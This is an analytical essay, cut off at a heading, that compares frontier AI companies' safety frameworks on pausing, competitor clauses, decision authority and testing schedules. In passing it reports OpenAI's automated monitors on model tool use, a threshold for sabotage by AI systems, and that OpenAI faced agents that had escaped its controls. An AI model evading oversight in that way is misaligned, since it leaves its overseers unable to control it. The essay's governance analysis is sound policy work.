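Google DeepMind's 2024 framework discussed putting work on hold when safeguards lagged behind a model. Version 3.0, from September 2025, instead describes when the company may continue training or release a model that has reached a threshold. The company accepts the risk if certain conditions are met, and it introduces the list of conditions with "for example".

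The words "for example" mean that the company can also accept a model for reasons not on the list. One listed reason is close to circular, because the company may proceed if safeguards have brought the risk to an appropriate level, and one consideration in judging this is whether they have reduced it to an acceptable level.

The passage doesn't mention stopping work. A reader can infer from its list of acceptable cases that work stops on a model that fits none of them. METR evidently reads it this way, because it quotes the list under both of its headings on halting. But Google DeepMind did not commit to any consequence there, so it copied only the form of Anthropic's pause. Its review before external release, in which an internal body has to accept a safety case, is a firmer control, but it doesn't cover training.

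### Meta, Microsoft, G42 and the others

Meta wrote the most detailed procedure for pausing. If a model appears to "uniquely enable" one of its published threat scenarios, Meta pauses development before investigating. It then tries to reduce the risk and checks whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. If they would, Meta adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. If not, development stays paused until the safeguards are adequate.

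A company that wanted to avoid a pause could use the reassessment to do so. But reassessing is also reasonable, because a model that solves the laboratory work has not enabled an attack if the attacker still can't get the materials. Meta would have to change its framework to avoid a pause this way, and the framework is public, so outsiders should be able to notice. Meta copied the substance of Anthropic's pause, although the word "uniquely" makes its trigger hard to meet.

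Microsoft promises that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices can address that risk. No other company covers both activities as plainly.

G42's rule is the closest to Anthropic's in structure because it ties each kind of pause to the missing safeguard. If G42 lacks the necessary security for its model weights, development "must be paused". If it lacks the necessary safeguards on use, deployment "must be restricted", which is weaker because G42 could comply by selling to fewer customers. G42 therefore adopted Anthropic's commitment to halt training, but only the structure of its ban on release.

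Amazon tests a model again after adding safeguards. If the safeguards still do not control the dangerous ability, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found better ones. This commitment is as firm as Anthropic's rule on release, but METR found no promise from Amazon to stop training.

If Magic's models pass the company's coding benchmark score before it has developed adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it "will halt further model development" until the tests are ready. Outsiders could check that score. Anthropic's 2023 pause had no such number as a trigger, so Magic went further than Anthropic in this respect. Magic's promise about actual danger is looser. When a model crosses a "red-line", the measures Magic will adopt include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case".

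The remaining promises are weak. xAI's release criteria include its limit on answers to restricted queries and a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Nvidia promises to have mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary" but does not promise to use them. Naver writes that it "should" deploy only systems whose safeguards have proven effective.

### One model under five policies

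The differences are easier to see when several policies are applied to the same hypothetical model. Suppose a company finishes training a model in November 2025 and has not released it. The company concludes from its tests that the model can help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Neither the safeguards on use nor the weight security for such a model is ready.

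Anthropic would place the model at its lower weapons threshold, which calls for ASL-3, and OpenAI would place it at High. Google DeepMind would place it at its single CBRN level if it judged that the help would add expected harm "at severe scale". Microsoft would rate it High if it helped someone with a STEM education, and Critical if it greatly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. Meta would rate it Critical if it uniquely enabled a whole threat scenario, and High if it gave significant help short of that.

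| Company | Must | May | Need not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reduce the risk promptly; pause training of equally capable or stronger models until ASL-3 security is in place; notify the US government | Use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers | Delete the weights, unless interim security measures fail |
| OpenAI | Keep the model from outside users until the risk is low enough; apply High security controls | Continue training; use the model internally | Halt development, which it must do only at Critical |
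| Google DeepMind | Have an internal body accept a safety case before outside release | Continue training if it judges security adequate | Reach the recommended security level |
| Microsoft | Bring the risk down to medium; pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate it | Argue that unfinished safeguards are not the same as a risk it cannot mitigate | Set a deadline for finishing them |
| Meta | At Critical, pause development and investigate; at High, withhold the model | Add threat scenarios and reassess a Critical model | Stop development at High |

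By default, none of the five would release the model the next day, but they differ on training. Anthropic must stop training models as capable as this one, because a thief could steal the next one just as easily. OpenAI can continue training. Its policy requires security controls during the development of a High model, but requires a halt only at Critical. If the controls were not ready, OpenAI would be breaking its own rule and would have no rule about what to do next.

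Microsoft's wording supports two readings of when it "cannot" mitigate a risk. The pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", which suggests that Microsoft had in mind dangers for which nobody has a working safeguard. On that reading, a company that knows how to protect a model but hasn't finished the work could say that the commitment does not apply yet. On a stricter reading, a company without working safeguards cannot mitigate the risk today and must pause.

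At Meta, a pause depends on whether the model is unique in what it enables. If an equally capable model is already on the market, this one might no longer be rated Critical, and training could continue.

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated a model Critical if it could help anyone, including people with no scientific training, make a known weapon. OpenAI would then have had to stop developing the model unless safeguards lowered its score. Version 2 rates such a model only High, so development can continue.

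### Why the pauses count with METR and score badly with SaferAI

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. No company scored above 50% on SaferAI's criterion for a policy on pausing.

METR asked whether a policy contains a passage about stopping. SaferAI's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain, come from a model of risk management in which a company pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of biological skills, with a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. If the safeguards cannot meet the standard, the company commits to stopping until they do.

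Microsoft commits firmly to pausing, but doesn't specify how large a risk must be, what "sufficiently" mitigating it means, or what evidence would allow work to resume. Two managers could look at the same model and safeguards, disagree about whether to pause, and both be following the policy. G42's policy is better because it refers to numbered levels of protection. But it describes those levels in phrases such as strong enough to resist "sophisticated attempts" at misuse, so deciding whether a model has reached one still takes judgment. The firm wording of these commitments adds little because each company alone decides whether the conditions for pausing have been met.

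METR's criteria are also generous in places. Its count for development includes Google DeepMind's list of acceptable cases and Nvidia's mention of mechanisms. A stricter count, requiring an explicit and obligatory promise to stop training, would leave six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, G42 and Magic. The same standard applied to release would remove Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. It would arguably add Magic, which METR leaves out although Magic requires safeguards before it makes dangerous models widely available. Seven companies, still a majority, would then have a real promise to withhold or restrict a model, so the low scores do not mean that companies declined to promise pauses.

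### Who takes the final decision

Most of the sentences about halting development or deployment use "we" without identifying who decides. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved any interim measures. OpenAI is more explicit than the rest and gives the decision to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed OpenAI's policy using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. They used a scale that co-author Jenny Davis had helped develop, which distinguishes between allowing, encouraging, requesting and demanding an action. A demand is something people cannot work around. They applied the scale to the framework's effects on OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory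 Group and the board's safety committee. They concluded that the framework requests some safety measures but demands none, and that it allows the chief executive to release models more dangerous than it otherwise permits.

The evidence about the chief executive's power is strong. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, decides the resources for carrying out the framework, and can approve or reject the group's recommendations. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". It makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". These powers partly predate version 2, but some checks on them became weaker. Under the 2023 version, the leadership was to consult the board on appointments to the group, and the board was to receive a monthly risk report and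 the relevant documents without having to ask. Version 2 drops those arrangements but keeps the board's right to review and reverse decisions and to require reports.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This is true of every voluntary policy, including Anthropic's, so it can't show that OpenAI's is looser than the others. Their tables also leave out the sentences worded most like obligations: the requirement that High models "must have safeguards" before deployment and the instruction to halt at Critical. They may be right that these sentences could not stop a determined chief executive, but readers should see them before deciding.

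Their claim that OpenAI now "encourages" the release of Medium models is overstated. OpenAI already allowed such releases in 2023, and in version 2 it only dropped the Medium label. On their own scale, "allows" would be more accurate.

The board's power to reverse decisions is the main safeguard against the chief executive's discretion. Coggins and colleagues doubt that it works because the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, and because the board failed in its attempt to hold him to account in 2023. For the first point, they cite an OpenAI announcement from 2024, when the committee was formed, which doesn't establish who sat on it when they were writing. The failed attempt is better evidence, though it concerned Altman's job and not the release of a model.

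The title of Coggins and colleagues' paper is therefore right in a narrow sense. OpenAI's framework contains real rules, but the person who decides whether the company has met them is free to decide that it has. On that reading, OpenAI copied the substance of Anthropic's pause in 2023 but only its form in 2025. The rule on release is still worded as an obligation, but it has the same weakness. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only OpenAI, so their paper does not show whether OpenAI's leadership has more freedom than its rivals' leaders do. The other companies may have written less about how much freedom their leaders have.

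OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 contains no instruction to halt development. It states that a model with too much remaining risk "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds sufficient safeguards, and that a model with an acceptable risk "may be approved" for continued development. For details of who decides, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. The promise to stop training therefore appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which, unlike the Frontier Governance Framework, is not OpenAI's designated framework under California's law.

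### The case for discretion

Somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, usually from unclear evidence. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds give flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. Stelling and colleagues criticise the vague wording but accept that it may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

An automatic pause could also discourage caution. Companies now sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold because they can't rule it out. If every such declaration stopped training, a company would have a reason to keep testing until it could justify saying the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Companies may report capabilities more honestly if they have some discretion over the consequences.

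Stopping all work on a dangerous model can be a mistake, because researchers may need to keep working on it to learn how to control it. OpenAI exempted safety work from its 2023 halt for this reason. The leadership's right to act without the Safety Advisory Group can lead to stricter decisions as well as looser ones. The chief executive can stop a training run over a serious problem without waiting for the group to meet, and the board can order a stricter course than the one the chief executive chose.

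These are good reasons to let people judge, but not to let them judge in private. OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it loosens its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model. It doesn't promise to say so when its leadership rejects the advice of its safety group. It does publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. If OpenAI also committed to announcing each rejection and the reason for it, the chief executive would be just as free to decide, and outsiders could see how often it happened.

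### OpenAI's newer rules

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has written rules for stopping that are not in its framework. It set out the first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August during a slowdown in its training. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models whenever those models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

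This is more specific than anything about pausing in the Preparedness Framework. It has a trigger, a deadline, a consequence and named teams, and it puts the burden on those who want to continue. But it covers much less, because it stops one activity rather than the development of a model. Outsiders also cannot know how long a team took to pause.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. By November it had a firmer rule, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it moves to customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).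 The old clauses interrupted work when something went wrong, but the new rule keeps a model at its current stage until someone approves the next step. The rule does not guarantee a review by the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, which "may" be involved in these decisions.

OpenAI was adding these controls the same year Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. OpenAI also wants other developers to accept something similar. Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide capability limits, which developers could raise as confidence in safety techniques grew. InfoCom reports that the conditions for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

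## Clauses that depend on what rival developers do

A company that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. Several frameworks therefore contain competitor clauses, which tie a company's duties to what other developers do.

Some of these clauses let a company lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead with a dangerous model without comparable ones. Others change how a company measures danger, so that it considers only the harm its model would add beyond what people can already do with rivals' models, usually called marginal risk.

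Outsiders are more likely to notice when a company uses a permission to relax a rule than when it measures marginal risk, because a company that relaxes a rule accepts that the rule applied. A company that measures marginal risk may decide that its model never reached the threshold and so have no rule to relax.

### How the clauses spread

| Date | Framework | What a rival must have done | What the company may then do | Conditions |
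|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | A clearly bad actor scales so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments; make its case publicly as far as possible |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
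| February 2025 | Meta | Made a tool that enables the same attack | Rate its own model below Critical | None stated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI version 2 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Confirm the facts; add no meaningful overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Protects a similar model no better | Accept its own weight security as adequate | None stated |
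| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Creates risks that Anthropic cannot prevent | Proceed partly because its own model adds little | Explain the reasoning in a published report; get approval from the board and the Trust |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in response to a rogue developer, but the 2024 version extended this exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already endangering the world, the risk Anthropic added would be small, so the 2024 clause included a marginal-risk argument from the start. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI concludes that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

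OpenAI's clause came six months after Anthropic's broader one and has nearly the same trigger. Both companies wrote only that they might lower their safeguards. OpenAI left out Anthropic's duty to press for regulation but added other conditions, including a promise to share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. By the five-feature test, OpenAI's clause goes further than Anthropic's, because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used it and could examine part of the evidence.

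Those conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's filters stop half of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent that, but it is easiest to meet in the cases the clause covers, because people who can already get dangerous help from the rival gain little when OpenAI's filters get worse.

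Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 turned this warning into a test of whether the company's weight security matches that of other developers. Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce when it has relied on this test, so it copied only the form of Anthropic's permission.

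Meta's "uniquely enable" clause affects only how Meta measures a model's risk. If a rival's equally capable model kept Meta's own out of the Critical category, the strictest safeguards would never have applied, so Meta would not be relaxing any safeguard.

Fewer companies adopted the permission to relax safeguards in response to rivals than adopted capability thresholds, but OpenAI adopted it nearly intact, and it has lasted. OpenAI copied the substance of Anthropic's pause in 2023, then weakened it in 2025 in the same rewrite that introduced its competitor clause. The exception is therefore among the most faithfully copied parts of what Anthropic published, even though it weakens the other commitments. Here too, it is hard to establish who influenced whom, since ARC Evals had suggested a broad exception in its 2023 outline, before any of these companies adopted one.

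Marginal-risk measurement seems to have passed from rivals to Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic deliberately excluded rivals' language models from the baseline for its misuse threshold. Meta included competing tools in its baseline in 2025, Google DeepMind did so for weight security later that year, and Anthropic formally added marginal risk to its own policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind also began recommending safeguards to the whole field, without committing itself to them, about a year before Anthropic did the same.

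### An illustration with invented numbers

Relative tests are flawed because total risk can exceed what a society will tolerate even if every developer passes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a society will tolerate 100 expected deaths a year from the misuse of advanced models, and that existing models already account for 60. An absolute test would keep the total at or below 100. A relative test might let each developer release a model if it adds no more than 25% to the existing risk. If five developers release models in turn, and each adds as much as the test allows, the total rises to about 183 expected deaths a year.

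| Developer | Risk before release | Largest permitted addition | Risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 15.0 | 75.0 |
| B | 75.0 | 18.8 | 93.8 |
| C | 93.8 | 23.4 | 117.2 |
| D | 117.2 | 29.3 | 146.5 |
| E | 146.5 | 36.6 | 183.1 |

All five pass the test. Total risk exceeds the society's limit with C's release and ends at nearly twice that limit. E may add more than twice as much risk as A because the test allows larger increases when existing risk is higher. An absolute test would have let C add about 6 and D and E nothing.

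Real risks don't simply add up like this, since an attacker may need only one good model. Suppose the five models are equally capable and equally guarded, and that the risk is 150 if any of them is available and 60 if none is. Each developer can then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would save nobody, and each passes even a test that allows no added risk. The total is still 150, though the five could cut it to 60 by withdrawing their models together.

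Anthropic relied on this second situation, a collective-action problem, when it rewrote its policy. The arithmetic supports Anthropic's claim that one developer pausing alone may achieve little, but it also shows why risk can stay above any sensible limit indefinitely if every developer measures itself against the others.

### What Anthropic replaced in February 2026

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic said the old commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, while the risk to society depends on all of them. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic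 said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic wants third parties, ideally with legal powers, to judge whether each developer meets the second standard. It wrote of its recommendations for all developers that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

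| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; study the likeliest routes to such weapons and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
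| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical development work; systematic tests of alignment and jailbreaks | Protect against the strongest states, against insiders up to the chief executive, and against models with dangerous goals |

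The split matters much more in some rows than in others. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation itself but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where it plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses. Under version 2.2, the equivalent threshold called for a stricter level of protection that Anthropic had not yet defined. For automated research, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

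GovAI describes the change as a reversal. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic did give up its duty to either build stronger safeguards in time or stop.

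### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors with strong safety.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
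- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Version 3.0 calls a model "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help a team build a novel biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI progress that much would not trigger either promise to delay.

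The two promises also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all within a few months of a highly capable model, and two rivals can show that their models are safe but the third cannot. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety, so neither promise applies, even if Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of what it recommends. This is close to the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for the rewrite. The old policy called for a pause here by default, but if the third rival really lacked equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could have used an exception, in place since October 2024, to lower its own requirements.

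The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead also tends to expire as Anthropic carries it out, because it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and delaying shortens the lead. Anthropic might still gain useful time, since a company six months ahead could spend several of those months on safeguards. But Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which scenario it is in.

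Of the five features of a binding clause, the promises to delay have firm wording and a clear consequence. But their triggers depend on evidence about rivals that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic can end a delay by changing its mind about its lead. The pause in the 2023 policy depended on Anthropic's own model and safeguards, which made it easier to apply and, in principle, easier to check.

One new rule is stricter than before. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must say so in a public report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust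 must both approve the report. In 2023 Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about changes to the policy. The trustees can now veto the most tempting excuse for going ahead, but only when Anthropic is candid about relying on it.

### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic reached

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026 and has not restored the pause commitment. In version 3.1, released in April, it added that it might consider pausing even where none of the three scenarios applies. It called the April changes mostly clarifications. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in such cases. The appendix therefore does not forbid caution, but the sentence names no trigger and requires Anthropic only to consider a pause.

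Version 3.4, from July, narrowed the threshold for automated research. If AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but other factors kept the overall pace from rising, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that progress isn't compounding. But Anthropic designed this threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model, so the narrower wording also makes the promises to delay apply later.

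*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met the automated research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

If a highly capable model is imminent, the scenarios in the appendix should matter, but neither promise to delay obviously applies. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says only a few months often separate the leading American companies, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, which makes such evidence hard to have. The other promise requires strong evidence that every such competitor has contained its risks, and OpenAI spent much of 2026 dealing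 with agents that had escaped its controls.

On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless announced that it would postpone the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. This looks like the cautious action that version 3.1 left open. No clause required it, which is some evidence against the view that companies act only when a policy compels them. It also means that no published condition governs when the delay ends.

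Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will know when training starts. The post also describes an earlier pledge, from June 2026, to slow down if every rival did too, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival would always refuse. The November delay has no such condition, but Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are ready. The post's suspicion that the announcement served the share price is weaker, and the post notes that a stock index was adding Anthropic's shares that day.

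The November measures also separate what Anthropic does alone from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly reflects how much caution Anthropic thinks it must give up when it acts alone.

### Anthropic's reasons and how well they hold up

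In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, so that it would not remain alone in pausing, but its test results were too unclear to make a strong public case. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might find it impossible to build the safeguards needed for the most capable models.

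Anthropic considered defining the higher levels of its old policy so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because weak definitions would have preserved the appearance of a pause commitment and attracted less criticism.

Anthropic's argument from impossibility relies on RAND's judgment that level 5 security is not currently achievable. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security near level 4. RAND's judgment doesn't show that this lower level is out of reach, though one company may be unable to reach it quickly without slowing its other work.

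The collective-action argument is stronger, but it assumes that rivals would not respond to a pause. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Nobody has tested this, and a delay of a few weeks can't settle it. The argument also assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than those that would overtake it. Anthropic may be right that it is more careful, but every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause.

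The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding Anthropic's may change little. But each model that could escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, as in the first invented example above. Anthropic's clauses treat both kinds of risk alike.

GovAI reports another reason for dropping the pause. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, the early advocate of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 and has defended its reasoning. He sees little prospect of sufficient regulation. The incentive he and GovAI worry about was real, but it arose because Anthropic both judged whether a model had crossed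 the threshold and faced the consequences. Having an outsider make that judgment would have addressed the problem without dropping the pause, if a suitable one could be found.

The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI quotes Karnofsky as calling the old commitments "implied", and notes that others think they were stronger. Version 2.2 supports the critics, because in it Anthropic explicitly promised that it "will pause training" in stated circumstances. Karnofsky's side can answer that the footnote about competitors always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, and that anyone who had studied the whole document would have known this.

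### Honest limits or broken promises

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They compare three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the pause commitment and honour it, falling behind its rivals. The second was to keep the commitment but rely on the exception when the time came, which would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. The third was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the third because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice.

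This is persuasive if the promise was empty, and GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But a promise can influence a company even if the company might break it. GovAI acknowledges that under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory intervention. It thinks a report that admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not provoke the same reaction. It therefore expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though it is less worried about this than other critics are.

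GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. Neither would have required it to stop while others continued. The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, but not why it didn't make these less demanding commitments.

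Critics outside GovAI have been harsher. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt Anthropic, alongside its spending on faster AI research and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is a blunt version of the collective-action argument, and taken literally it would justify almost any pace of development. Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model and supporting California's law. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making those choices.

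By the autumn, Amodei was putting more weight on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that preventing harm now requires companies to improve their models more slowly as well as invest in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that in a world with many capable developers, the size of the risk still depends on how each one builds its models, including whether it will hold a model back. This is hard to reconcile with the gloomier reading of version 3.0, in which one company's restraint achieves little, and fits better with the policy's other half, a proposal for rules that bind everyone.

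GovAI had argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals do this by letting regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judge the risk unacceptable. An earlier draft bill that leaked from Anthropic was less convincing. thezvi thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

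### Whether rivals used the change as an excuse

GovAI's main worry about the rest of the industry was that other companies would cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without offering more transparency in exchange. So far no rival has publicly done this.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, published seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, was stricter on weight security than the previous version. It kept the test of matching others' security that DeepMind had adopted before the rewrite. DeepMind had little commitment to pausing that it could weaken, since version 3.0 contained no explicit promise to stop training.

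OpenAI is the closer case, but it doesn't appear to have used Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken its own commitments. In May 2026 it left the requirement to halt development at the Critical capability level out of its Frontier Governance Framework but kept it in its Preparedness Framework, and it added new controls on training that summer and autumn. There is less evidence about the other developers because METR's comparison of their policies dates from December 2025, two months before the rewrite.

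Less than a year has passed, however, and companies revise these documents slowly. OpenAI had not published its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early November. OpenAI's halt at Critical is the most prominent pause promise still in force at a leading rival, and version 2 of the framework already has a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. If OpenAI turns the halt into a recommendation for the whole industry, as Anthropic did with its own pause, GovAI's worry will have come true.

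## Evaluation schedules, outside checks and rules for amendment

A company learns that a model has crossed a threshold only by testing it. The value of its other promises therefore depends on how often it tests, who checks the results and how easily it can rewrite the rules afterwards. Around the time of the British AI summit in November 2023, Anthropic named frequent testing and the AI Safety Levels as the two major components of its policy.

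### Testing schedules in the first frameworks

The earliest frameworks gave numbers for testing that a reader can compare directly.

| Framework | Rise in effective compute that calls for new tests | Longest time between tests | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months | Commitment |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None stated | Commitment |
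| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Aim |

Naver's framework, also from 2024, has the same two numbers as Google DeepMind's, three months and a sixfold rise, so Naver probably modelled its schedule on Google DeepMind's rather than Anthropic's.

A compute rule obliges a company to test unfinished models. If a training run will use 64 times the effective compute of the last model tested, a company that tests at every doubling has to test six times during the run. A company that tests at every fourfold increase has to test three times, and one that tests at every sixfold increase has to test twice. Each round takes work because an unfinished model hasn't had the later stages of training and may fail a test that the finished model would pass. Anthropic promised to fine-tune its partly trained models before testing them, and warned that serious tests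 could be very time-consuming.

The calendar rule covers models that have finished training. People keep finding better prompts and tools for existing models, so a model can become more dangerous without any new training. If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale could pass the warning tests, version 1.0 required the company to stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for a safety emergency.

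Anthropic's three-month limit narrows the difference between its fourfold compute rule and OpenAI's twofold rule. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so it doubles about every 3.8 months, quadruples every 7.6 months and grows sixfold every 9.8 months. At that rate, OpenAI's rule would require about three rounds of tests a year, and Anthropic's three-month limit would require four. The compute rules matter more when one large training run multiplies effective compute within a few weeks.

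A longer interval between tests also needs a larger safety margin. Anthropic set its warning tests at a sixth of the danger point, which left some room for error with a fourfold interval. With the same margin and a sixfold interval, a model could pass one test just below the warning line and be almost at the danger point by the next. Google DeepMind would have needed a wider margin than Anthropic's to get the same protection.

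OpenAI set no fixed interval for testing, but it promised to test "as often as needed" to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and it required its staff to report on risk every month. This counts as copying the substance of Anthropic's schedule, and OpenAI's compute trigger was stricter than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind copied only the form, because it presented its schedule as an aim, which doesn't oblige it to test.

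### What happened to the numbers

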